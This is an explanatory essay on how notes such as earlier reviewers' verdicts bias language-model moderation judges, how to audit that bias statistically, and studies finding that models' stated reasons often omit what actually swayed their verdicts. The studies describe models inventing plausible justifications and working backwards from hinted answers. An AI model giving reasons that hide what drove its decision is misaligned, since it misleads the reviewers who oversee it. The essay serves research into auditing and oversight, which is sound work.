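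Which of these matters more depends on how often the earlier reviewer is right. Suppose a judge is right on 750 of 1,000 cases, and an earlier reviewer with independent errors is right on 90%. The reviewer then contradicts the judge on 75 cases where the judge is right and 225 where the judge is wrong. At Sonnet's rates, showing the earlier verdict would overturn about 14 correct verdicts and fix about 68 wrong ones, a net gain of 54. With the added instruction, the net gain would be only 23. If the reviewer is right on just 60% of cases, showing the verdict would cause a net loss of 9 without the instruction and a net gain of 3 with it. The two approaches do equally well when the reviewer is right about 68% of the time.

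Real earlier verdicts are often less useful than in this calculation. If the first reviewer is a similar model, it will seldom be right on the cases the judge would get wrong alone. Earlier verdicts are also less reliable in appeals, because people mostly contest decisions they believe are wrong. A reviewer who is right on 90% of all posts could easily be right on only 60% of the appealed ones. The software can withhold the earlier verdict until the model has decided and then compare the two, so that the earlier verdict is used without influencing the new one.

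## Whether the model's stated reasons reveal the note's influence

Moderation prompts often ask for a short reason as well as a verdict. In experiments on judging texts, answering exam questions and deciding loan applications, models often gave reasons that left out something that had influenced their decisions. A reviewer who only reads the reasons may therefore miss verdicts that were biased by a note.

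### Faithful and plausible reasons

A model's explanation is *faithful* if it names what influenced the verdict, and *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing. Many explanations are both, but a model can write a convincing reason that has little to do with how it reached its verdict.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four criteria for a faithful *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer:

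- Each step matters, so replacing it with its opposite would change the answer.
- The answer depends on the stated reasoning and not on some other factor.
- The reasoning includes every important cause.
- The steps follow proper standards, such as logic or law. This criterion is less strict, because a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately.

A faithful explanation includes whatever decided the verdict, though it doesn't have to list every calculation inside the model. Suppose a model flags "You people never learn" only because a note says that an earlier reviewer flagged it, but gives the reason that "you people" is a hostile generalisation. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful because it leaves out the note.

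### Three ways a note can affect the output

Suppose the comment comes from a thread about football supporters, and a careless reviewer has added the note "This comment attacks immigrants." The table gives three invented examples of what the note might change.

| What changes | Output without the note | Output with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Does not violate | Violates |
| Severity | Violates, severity 2 out of 5 | Violates, severity 4 out of 5 |
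| Reason | Violates: "'You people' is a hostile generalisation." | Violates: "The comment attacks immigrants as unable to learn." |

A flip rate counts only changes in the verdict. A change in severity can still matter to the user, because a platform might suspend an account at severity 4 but only hide the comment at severity 2. A change in the model's confidence can also determine whether a person reviews the case.

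In the third example, the model attributes the note's claim to the comment, which never mentions immigrants. A reviewer who trusts the model's reason could take it as independent support for the note, even though the claim came only from the note. One note can also cause all three changes at once.

### The Silent Judge

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether models mention labels that affect their choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and gave a brief reason each time. After each pair, the prompt labelled each text with a made-up date (1950 or 2025) or source (a human expert, a human, an LLM or an unknown source). The researchers then swapped the labels and ran the test again.

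For example, GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and the other 1950. With the labels swapped, it chose the same answers 42% of the time, a shift of 30 percentage points. The table gives the shift toward the first label named in each row.

| Labels | GPT-4o, answers | Gemini, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
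| 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Expert over unknown | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human over LLM | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| LLM over unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the models prefer experts, then humans, then LLMs, then unknown sources. Parts of this order are uncertain. The researchers never compared an expert directly with a human, and they tested the expert label only on GPT-4o. With 100 pairs, a net shift of five or fewer could easily be chance, and every shift in the last row is that small. However, these are net shifts, so more choices may have changed than the figures show.

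The models justified their choices by qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. None of the reasons mentioned a label, so a reader could not tell from them that the labels had influenced the choices. Some of that influence may have been warranted, since an expert's answer to a factual question is more likely to be right.

A follow-up paper, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), covered six models and added labels for the writer's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Most models still mentioned the labels rarely or never. On the stories, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points toward the text dated 2025, and it never mentioned the date.

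There were exceptions on the factual questions. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons, and its choices shifted by 32 points. It also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, but swapping those labels caused a net shift of only three points. Whether the stated reasons mention a label is therefore weak evidence of whether the label changed the choice.

### True, flipped and placebo labels

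Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether a different judging procedure could reduce the influence of labels. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of the same document and could call a tie. In the main test, the two summaries were paraphrases written by a single LLM, so a tie was usually the right answer. Two people each checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties.

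The models judged each pair of summaries without labels and with three kinds of label. The "true" labels attributed summary 1 to an LLM and summary 2 to older summarising software, and the "flipped" labels reversed this. The placebo labels were credible-looking badges with no useful information. In the main test, one LLM wrote both summaries, so the "true" label on summary 2 was false.

The researchers compared three procedures:

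- In the direct procedure, the model gives a verdict and a brief reason.
- In the criteria procedure, the prompt also tells the model to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- In the evidence-first procedure, which they call *Proof-Before-Preference*, the model first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations and no verdict. It can't change these notes afterwards, and it must base its scores and verdict on them alone.

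They measured label anchoring as

Anchoring = F / (F + O + T)

F is the increase in the share of verdicts for the summary the label favours, compared with the same test without labels. O is the increase for the other summary, and T is the increase in ties. Decreases count as zero. A score of 1 means all the increase went to the favoured summary, and 0 means none did.

With true labels, the direct procedure scored 1.00 for every model, the criteria procedure 0.91–1.00, and the evidence-first procedure 0.00–0.77. With flipped labels, the direct procedure scored about 0, but the counts behind the scores do not support reading this as immunity. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each model preferred summary 1 under the direct procedure.

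| Model | No labels | True labels | Flipped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Flipped labels changed at least a quarter of each model's verdicts. The score doesn't reflect this because its formula treats a shift toward summary 2 as the expected effect of flipped labels, and the verdicts moved toward summary 1. Almost any label, regardless of its content, seems to have pushed these models toward summary 1. The score can also exaggerate small shifts. Qwen's score of 0.77 under the evidence-first procedure came from a shift of only 13 verdicts in 1,000. The exact size of the shifts with flipped labels is uncertain because the paper's own breakdown of them doesn't match the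 counts above.

The number of ties is a clearer measure. The direct procedure never produced a tie. The criteria procedure produced 710–840 ties per 1,000 pairs without labels but only 71–240 with them, so considering the criteria didn't protect the models from the labels' influence, possibly because the published prompt still has the models give the verdict before the explanation. The evidence-first procedure produced 816–937 ties in every condition.

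In another test, the models saw the flipped labels first and then the true ones. They changed 76–85% of their verdicts under the direct and criteria procedures, and 5–22% under the evidence-first procedure. Nearly all the pairs were equal, so the test favored a procedure that usually calls a tie and didn't show how well it would protect a correct verdict. The evidence-first procedure's advantage might be smaller in moderation, where a model often has to choose between two labels.

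Tapwal and colleagues also report that the models rewrote their reasons heavily when labels appeared, even when the verdict stayed the same. The average change was 0.75–0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). Under their formula, two reasons score that high only if they are closer to opposites than to unrelated texts, which is implausible for reasons about the same summaries. The reported size of the change is therefore unreliable, though the models may have rewritten their reasons.

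A test with padding is closer to the third kind of change in the invented examples. The researchers added redundant text to one summary to see whether models would praise the extra length as detail. Reasons of this kind made up 30–55% of the total under the direct procedure, 48–70% under the criteria procedure and 15–26% under the evidence-first procedure.

### How often reasoning models mention a hint

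Research on whether models report such influences goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as (B). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' step-by-step explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the wrong answers.

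In later studies, researchers usually ask a model the same question with and without a hint, keep the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted one, and count how often the model's reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

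A model may even invent steps that lead to a hinted answer. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem given with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that used a value of 0.8 and arrived at 4. An analysis of its internal activity indicated that it had worked backwards from the 4 to get the 0.8.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, found higher rates in 12 open reasoning models, which mentioned the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it changed the answer. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was only weakly related to them.

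The model's reasoning acknowledged hints least often when they most resembled moderation notes. When the prompt claimed that the model had given the hinted answer in an earlier conversation, the reasoning acknowledged this in 35.5% of cases, compared with 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 79.4% for an answer supposedly taken from a database without permission.

These rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its earlier result, probably in part because the hints were more explicit. The rates also depend on the counting method. For the professor's opinion, a classifier that began by searching for words such as "professor" gave a rate of 97.3%, compared with the 53.9% from a model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. So the models often mentioned the professor but presented the answer as their own conclusion.

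In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models, including newer commercial ones, in December 2025. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials overall. The rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3-235B, which had few trials, and was 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are not comparable with Young's because they include trials in which the hint had no effect, so there was less reason to mention it. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no clear difference.

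When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes in 99.4% of trials. Mehta concludes that the models deliberately leave hints out of their stated reasons. The evidence doesn't support this, because the question suggested there were hints and the models could reread the prompt before answering.

Instructing the models to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100%, but it also produced apparent reports in 68.2% of trials with no hint. The 68.2% is probably too high, because the software counted any answer containing a word such as "hint" and so would count "I found no hints" as a report. More worryingly, in a separate comparison, the models followed wrong hints in 53.2% of trials with this instruction and 29.5% without it. Mehta didn't use matched questions in the two conditions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

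Training may make models more likely to mention hints that influence their answers. *CRoS* (2026) describes a training method and gives examples in which the trained model mentions the hint while models trained in other ways don't. In these examples, the trained model still switches from the right answer to the wrong one suggested by the hint. Such disclosure would help a moderation reviewer find the mistake but wouldn't prevent it.

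### What an appeal reviewer can learn from the reason

A reviewer usually sees the model's final answer but not the reasoning before it. Young searched both for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Among the models whose answers never contained such words, GPT-OSS-120B had them most often in its reasoning (93.0%). For DeepSeek-R1, the rates were 95.5% in the reasoning and 72.5% in the answers. Young describes the gap as suppression, but a short answer also has less room for such details.

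The difference matters on appeal. Suppose a note decided the verdict in 100 of 1,000 appealed cases, and models mention a note only when it decided the verdict. If they mention it in 28.6% of those 100 cases, about 71 of the stated reasons will leave it out, as will the reasons in the other 900 cases. When a reviewer sees no mention, the chance that the note decided the case falls only from 10% to about 7%. If the reviewer could read the full reasoning and the 87.5% rate applied, it would fall to about 1.4%. Both rates come from keyword searches on exam questions, so they give only a rough idea of the rates in moderation.

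Even a model's full reasoning can leave out an influence and give a sensible reason instead. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, changed single details in applications for jobs, loans and university places. Two of the loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other, reasoning that good credit outweighed the same debt. Someone reading either decision alone would probably find nothing wrong with it.

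Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in its reasoning for only 12.4% of the pairs of applications in which the decision changed. Some of those changes may have been run-to-run noise, in which case leaving out religion would be accurate, but noise alone can't explain the higher approval rate for minority religions.

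An appeal reviewer therefore shouldn't treat a reason that omits a note as evidence that the note had no effect. Comparing each claim in the reason with the comment is more useful. If the reason mentions immigrants and the comment doesn't, the claim must have come from somewhere else, possibly a note. This check works only for the third kind of change. It can't detect a note that led the model to read "you people" more harshly, because those words are in the comment.

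The reviewer should also judge the comment before reading the model's reason. The reason supports the model's verdict, so it could anchor the reviewer, as an earlier verdict can anchor a model.

### Whether a reason has to describe the cause

One could object that a stated reason should justify a verdict, not explain what caused it. Lawyers assess a court's judgment by whether the law and the facts support it, regardless of what the judge was thinking. Some moderation research asks models for this kind of justification. After each verdict, Majumdar and colleagues told the model to give only its justification, not its reasoning process. *VARM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of abusive speech in Chinese, has models state details such as the target and the author's stance so that software can check them. It does not claim that these statements reveal the model's hidden computation.

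The objection also weakens the evidence from *The Silent Judge*, which asked models why the chosen text was better. "Because its label says 2025" would be a strange answer to that question. The models never mentioned the label, so readers can't detect its influence from the stated reasons, but the models might have disclosed it if the prompt had asked what affected their choice.

For clear violations, a justification is often enough. If a comment calls Muslims vermin, the user can see which words broke which rule, and the verdict is right even if a note also influenced the model.

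Borderline comments are different because good justifications exist for both verdicts. A model can justify flagging "You people never learn" as a hostile generalisation, or allowing it because it names no protected group. If the note determines the verdict, two users could post the same words in the same setting and get opposite verdicts, each with an acceptable justification. The loan decisions have this problem, since the same debt supported both a rejection and an approval.

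A stated reason can still be tested by checking whether it helps predict what the model will do when someone edits the input. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge explanations this way. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 runs for a function with parameters named "max" and "min". The proposed explanation was that the names had misled the model. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" cut the errors to one in 30 runs, as that explanation predicts.

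If "you people" is the real reason for a verdict, replacing those words with "you season-ticket holders" should change the verdict, and removing an irrelevant note should not. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026), which scores hate-speech explanations, includes a related check of whether the words a model quotes support its verdict. Tools that read a model's internal activity aren't yet a good substitute for such experiments. Karvonen and colleagues tried three, and none helped another model predict the effect of an edit.

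Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object instead that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false, because any short text leaves out most of what happens inside a model. They generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention a hint that had changed the answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance was close to 90% for the small model Gemma-3-4B but below 50% for two small Llama models. When the hint was in the question's metadata, extra responses made little difference. A reviewer handling an appeal normally sees only one response, so the improvement from generating more wouldn't help much.

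Their other experiment is better evidence that the reasoning isn't just an excuse for an answer already chosen. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing the professor's hint, but that didn't mention it, and placed it under the original question without the hint. The hinted answer still became more likely, so the hint had shaped the reasoning, and the reasoning had affected the answer. Reasoning can affect the answer only when it comes first. In *The Silent Judge*, the output format put the choice before the stated reason, so the reason couldn't have affected the choice.

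## How to test whether notes are weighed fairly

A model's stated reasons often leave out a note that changed its verdict, so testers have to compare verdicts rather than rely on those reasons. In a *paired audit*, the model judges the same posts several times with different notes, and the tester counts which verdicts change. The tester compares each post only with itself, so a difference between easy and hard posts can't be mistaken for an effect of the note.

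### Behavioural testing and counterfactual fairness

Software engineers often test a program by changing its input and checking its output, without looking at the code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this approach to language software in a method called CheckList. It has three kinds of test, all of which suit moderation:

- A *minimum functionality test* uses simple examples with obvious answers, such as a comment calling Muslims vermin.
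- An *invariance test* changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the output, for example by adding a placebo note.
- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should affect the output in a known direction. A note that "you people" means football supporters, for instance, should make removal less likely under a rule against ethnic hatred.

Invariance and directional tests can find serious faults without correct labels, because the tester compares the outputs with each other. Ribeiro and colleagues tested Google's commercial sentiment analyser, which rates text as positive or negative. Swapping one place name for another changed its rating in 20.8% of cases, and adding a negative phrase such as "You are lame" made the rating noticeably more positive in 34.6%.

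*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) provides 29 tests of this kind for hate speech, based on earlier research and interviews with civil society groups. The tests pair hateful posts with harmless ones that use similar words, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it, which gives an audit useful clear cases. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages but omits reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. An audit of notes about the author's group would therefore need its own examples of reclaimed slurs.

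The idea of changing only a person's group comes from *counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017. By their definition, a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) applies a simpler version to toxicity classifiers by swapping the group named in a comment and comparing the scores. The paper allows exceptions because replacing "women" with "men" in "women belong in the kitchen" also removes a stereotype. Changing the group in a note avoids this problem because the post stays the same.

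### The versions of each post

For the earlier example, "You people never learn" in a thread about football, the model should judge these versions, each in a fresh conversation:

| Version | Invented example | Fair response |
|---|---|---|
| No note | The rule and the comment | The starting point |
| No note, repeated | The same input again | Any change is random |
| True relevant note | "The thread is about supporters of a losing football club." | Removal becomes less likely |
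| False note | "The thread is about a new mosque." | Depends on whether the model could detect the error |
| Placebo note | A sentence of similar length about resetting a password | No change |
| Swapped note (two versions) | "The author is a 58-year-old man" or "…woman" | The same verdict for both |

A test needs false notes because a model can depend heavily on notes in ways that don't show when the note is true or absent. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the tag "(Reward: 5)" always marked the right option. Without the tag, the models still answered 72–78% of questions correctly on average. When the tag marked a wrong option, they chose that option 97–100% of the time. A moderation model trained on cases that include a reliable reviewer's verdict could develop the same weakness, and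 a test that only removed the verdict would not reveal it.

If nothing in the post contradicts a false note, the model should give it the same weight as a true one. Testing the model with false notes then measures how much damage a bad record or a dishonest user could do.

The placebo should match the real note in length, style, position and apparent authority. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether giving old and new versions of a model the same facts about a research proposal would bring their scores closer together. The facts narrowed the gap by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance, while placebo packets narrowed it by 0.11–0.17. Without the placebo, the researchers might have mistaken an effect of the format for an effect of the facts.

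Borrowing a real note from another post is an easy way to match style, but the borrowed note can make a false claim about the new post, and then it is no longer a placebo. When Zhang and Yang attached a list of another proposal's defects to a sound proposal, every model they tested scored the sound proposal lower. A borrowed reviewer's flag also makes a claim about the post, unlike a borrowed definition of an unrelated slang word.

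Swapped notes should use several examples for each group. If "Greg" stands for all white men and "Jamal" for all Black men, any difference in verdicts could come from those two names rather than from race. Young and Matthews (2026) used two names per group for this reason in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* In their earlier audit of hospital triage, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), they also swapped names within the same group, such as "Keisha" for "Aaliyah". If swaps within a group change as many decisions as swaps between groups, there is little evidence that the group matters.

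A swap between groups can also miss a bias that affects both. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports that replacing one religion with another barely changed a toxicity classifier's scores, possibly because the classifier treated any mention of religion as similarly toxic. The tester should therefore compare both versions with one without a note. When a swap changes the note's source, such as from "a trained moderator" to "another user", some difference in verdicts is justified if one source is more reliable.

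Someone who didn't write the notes should check them before they are added to the prompt. In *Qistas*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) reviewed draft fairness tests for Iraqi Arabic and found that 24 of 25 groups of items failed at least one check. In some groups, swapping a word broke the grammar, and in others the scoring criteria had leaked into the prompt.

### Random variation and small edits

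Models can give different verdicts on identical input. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 16 invented medical cases, running each case ten times on five of the models and six times on the other, and compared the decisions from every pair of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different decisions in 8.7% of comparisons, and the other models ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Claude's decisions on whether to move a patient to intensive care differed in 2.2% of comparisons. Its decisions on whether to urge caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria, differed in 17.9%.

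Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, helps but may not be enough. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering it from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate between identical runs from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. An audit should use the live system's temperature and run the versions in random order so that a change in the service doesn't affect only one of them.

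A small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues shows how easily noise can look like bias. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions, but repeating the original description also changed 5. The researchers then found they had accidentally reworded part of the original prompt, which made even that comparison unreliable.

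Subtracting the random flip rate from the flip rate with a note doesn't give the share of verdicts the note changed. If δ is the change in a post's chance of removal, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

expected flip rate = average random flip rate of the two versions + average of δ²

Suppose every post has a 45% chance of removal without a note and a 55% chance with one. Two identical runs would disagree on 49.5% of posts, and a run with the note would disagree with a run without it on 50.5%. The flip rate rises by just one percentage point, although the note leads to 100 more removals per 1,000 posts. A flip rate close to that of identical runs is therefore poor evidence that a note has no effect.

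Repeating the same prompt also doesn't measure how sensitive a model is to small edits. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed 14.9% of a model's answers, while paraphrasing one sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1%. In another experiment, 14 of 24 results exceeded the random variation between runs, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. A tester can make the same comparison by rewording the note.

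The paraphrase should change about as much text as the edit under test, because longer edits cause more flips. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of changed text from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14%.

A biased model can have similar flip rates for paraphrases and gender swaps, since paraphrases might change verdicts in both directions while a gender swap changes them mostly in one. In a test on short biographies, changing a man to a woman consistently lowered a model's estimated probability that the person was a professor rather than a nurse. But the swap's flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than a paraphrase's, because few estimates crossed the cut-off. If the model provides probabilities, the tester should compare those as well as the verdicts.

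### An invented audit of 1,000 posts

Suppose a platform adds the line "The author is a 58-year-old man from a small town" to 1,000 posts. The rule doesn't make age, gender or location relevant, so the line shouldn't change any verdicts. Adding it changes 60 verdicts from "allow" to "remove" and 20 from "remove" to "allow". The flip rate is 80/1,000, or 8%, and the net shift is 40/1,000, or 4 percentage points toward removal.

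*McNemar's test* measures how surprising such an imbalance would be if the line had no overall tendency in either direction. The 920 unchanged verdicts don't affect the result. Each of the 80 flips would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The statistic is

(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 1,600 / 80 = 20

By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. It would reach 20 or more less than once in 100,000 audits, so with a result that high, the line almost certainly made the model stricter.

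These are the results for all the versions, including the repeated run and a placebo of the same length:

| Comparison | To "remove" | To "allow" | Flip rate | Net shift (points) | McNemar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note → no note again | 26 | 24 | 5.0% | +0.2 | 0.1 |
| No note → author line | 60 | 20 | 8.0% | +4.0 | 20.0 |
| No note → placebo | 38 | 18 | 5.6% | +2.0 | 7.1 |
| Placebo → author line | 45 | 25 | 7.0% | +2.0 | 5.7 |
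| "Man" → "woman" | 22 | 28 | 5.0% | −0.6 | 0.7 |

Half the shift also occurs with the placebo, so it probably comes from adding any text at all. The other half seems to come from the line's content, but not from the author's gender, since changing "man" to "woman" makes little difference. The tester would have to change age and location separately to find out whether either is responsible.

A tester should compare the effects of the placebo and the author line directly. Finding a significant effect for the author line but not for the placebo doesn't show that the two effects differ, because one could fall just above the significance threshold and the other just below it.

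McNemar's test can miss real effects that cancel out. If a note causes 40 removals of posts in one dialect and 40 approvals in another, the statistic is zero, so testers should decide in advance which languages, rules and groups to examine separately. With fewer than about 25 flips, they should use the exact version of the test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. Five flips in the same direction give a probability of 6.25%, so a result needs at least six flips to pass the 5% threshold, even if they all go the same way.

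### Adding the correct labels

The test so far shows that the author line makes the model stricter, but not whether it makes the model less accurate. Suppose human reviewers find that 300 of the 1,000 posts break the rule and 700 don't. The 80 flips then divide as follows:

| | Moved to "remove" | Moved to "allow" |
|---|---|---|
| Post breaks the rule | 24 positive flips | 12 negative flips |
| Post is acceptable | 36 negative flips | 8 positive flips |

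There are 48 negative flips and 32 positive ones, so the model makes 16 more errors. McNemar's test on these two numbers gives (48 − 32)²/80 = 3.2, which is below 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. The evidence that the model became stricter is much stronger than the evidence that it became less accurate.

Net removals rise by 12 among the 300 violating posts and by 28 among the 700 acceptable posts, which is 4 percentage points in both groups. The model therefore becomes stricter but no better at telling the two kinds of post apart. A useful note should increase the gap between their removal rates.

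### Comparing the observed shift with the warranted one

Ideally, a placebo or an irrelevant detail changes verdicts no more than random variation does. If relevant notes never flip a verdict, the model may be ignoring good evidence.

Suppose an earlier reviewer flagged 400 posts that the model would allow on its own. In past cases like these, the reviewer was four times as likely to flag a violation as an acceptable post. If the platform removes posts with at least a 50% chance of being a violation, then by Bayes' rule the flag should change the verdict on any post the model put between 20% and 50% before seeing the flag. Suppose 90 of the 400 posts are in that range.

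| | Model changes to "remove" | Model keeps "allow" |
|---|---|---|
| Flag should change the verdict | 50 | 40 |
| Flag should not change the verdict | 10 | 300 |

The model changes 60 verdicts when it should change 90. It misses 40 warranted changes and makes 10 unwarranted ones, for a total of 50 mistakes. A model that never changed its verdict would make 90. Comparing the number of changes isn't enough, because a model could change exactly 90 verdicts, all on the wrong posts.

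If the tester can estimate the model's probabilities, either directly or from repeated runs, the weight it gives a note is

weight = change in log-odds / logarithm of the note's likelihood ratio

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of a violation divided by the chance of no violation. A weight of 1 is fair. A model that moves from 30% to 40% when the reviewer's flag is added gives the flag a weight of about 0.3, and one that moves from 30% to 80% gives it a weight of about 1.6. Measuring the weight reveals underweighting and overweighting even when the verdict stays the same.

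Both calculations depend on accurate starting probabilities. If the model assigns a 30% probability of violation to posts, but half of them break the rule, the tester should first correct the model's estimates using labelled posts.

A likelihood ratio is hard to estimate for a note that explains what a post means. The tester can instead show the post to some human reviewers with the note and to others without it, and use the difference between their verdicts as the standard. Dorn and colleagues' study of reclaimed slurs provides a similar standard, because its annotators judged each post under both assumptions about the author. This approach is less suitable for notes that report earlier verdicts, because people may also give those too much weight.

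### Borderline posts

A few uncertain posts often produce most of the flips. In the ten-run experiment by Bellibatlu and colleagues, Claude gave the same decision in all ten runs for 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so all the random variation came from the other 21. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) describes a similar pattern in chatbots, which consistently refused most harmful requests but wavered on a smaller set.

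An audit should report flip rates separately for clear and borderline posts. Suppose the rate is 14% for borderline posts and 2% for clear ones. If half the posts in the audit are borderline, the overall flip rate is 8%. If only 10% of the platform's real posts are borderline, the rate in ordinary use would be about 3.2%.

The tester needs one set of runs to identify the borderline posts and a separate set to measure how a note changes the verdicts. A post with a 50% chance of removal will come out as "allow" in about half of all runs. If the tester selects such posts because they came out as "allow" in one run, and then compares that run with one that includes a note, about half of them will move to "remove" even if the note does nothing.

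### Resampling and multiple comparisons

Rerunning a model on the same posts provides less evidence than testing it on more posts. If the model gave identical verdicts in ten runs of the invented audit, counting every run would turn the 60 and 20 flips into 600 and 200. McNemar's statistic would rise from 20 to 200, even though the repeat runs added no new information.

*Bootstrap resampling* avoids this by treating each post as a unit. The software draws 1,000 posts at random from the original 1,000, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the verdicts for each post together. It calculates the net shift, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For the author line, that interval would be roughly 2.3 to 5.7 percentage points.

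If several posts come from the same template, account or thread, the software should draw whole groups rather than single posts, because posts in a group tend to behave alike. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined nine pairs of neighbouring models on a public ranking. Four were too close for the test to separate reliably, and grouping the questions by subject raised that number to six.

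Testing many notes also raises the chance of a false positive. With 20 independent tests of notes that have no effect, the chance of at least one result below the 5% threshold is 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* addresses this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. The invented audit has four tests besides the repeated run, so the threshold becomes 1.25%. The results for the author line and the placebo are below that threshold, but the difference between them, with a probability of about 1.7%, is above it.

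*Holm's method* gives the same protection against false positives but is less likely to miss real effects. It tests the smallest probability against 5%/4, the next against 5%/3, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The third probability then has to be below 2.5%, so the difference between the author line and the placebo passes. Testers should choose the method before seeing the results.

For a broad search, testers can instead control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. Young and Matthews did this for 1,386 comparisons in their second study, and none remained significant.

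### How many posts are enough

An audit's *minimum detectable effect* is the net shift it would find 80% of the time. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) derives it for McNemar's test from the number of items and how often the two versions disagree. With the usual 5% threshold, it is approximately

minimum detectable shift = 2.8 × √(flip rate / number of posts)

| Posts | Flip rate of 8% | Flip rate of 20% |
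|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 300 | 4.6 points | 7.2 points |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 4.0 points |
| 5,000 | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |

If 8% of verdicts flip in a test of 100 posts, all eight flips would have to go the same way to show a consistent shift. Detecting a shift of one percentage point at that flip rate takes about 6,300 posts. Reducing random variation also helps, because random flips make a consistent shift harder to detect.

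Ordinary sample-size calculators can mislead here because many assume that each version is tested on different items. Kotawala gives an example that needs 1,028 paired items, but three common formulas or calculators lead to 515 if the user applies a standard-looking adjustment for pairing.

An audit that finds no significant effect may have been too small to detect one. To show that a note has little effect, the platform should first decide how large a shift it would tolerate, perhaps one percentage point in either direction. The 90% confidence interval for the shift must then fall entirely inside that range. With 1,000 posts and a flip rate of 5%, the interval would extend about 1.2 points to each side, so it wouldn't fit inside the range even if the observed shift were zero.

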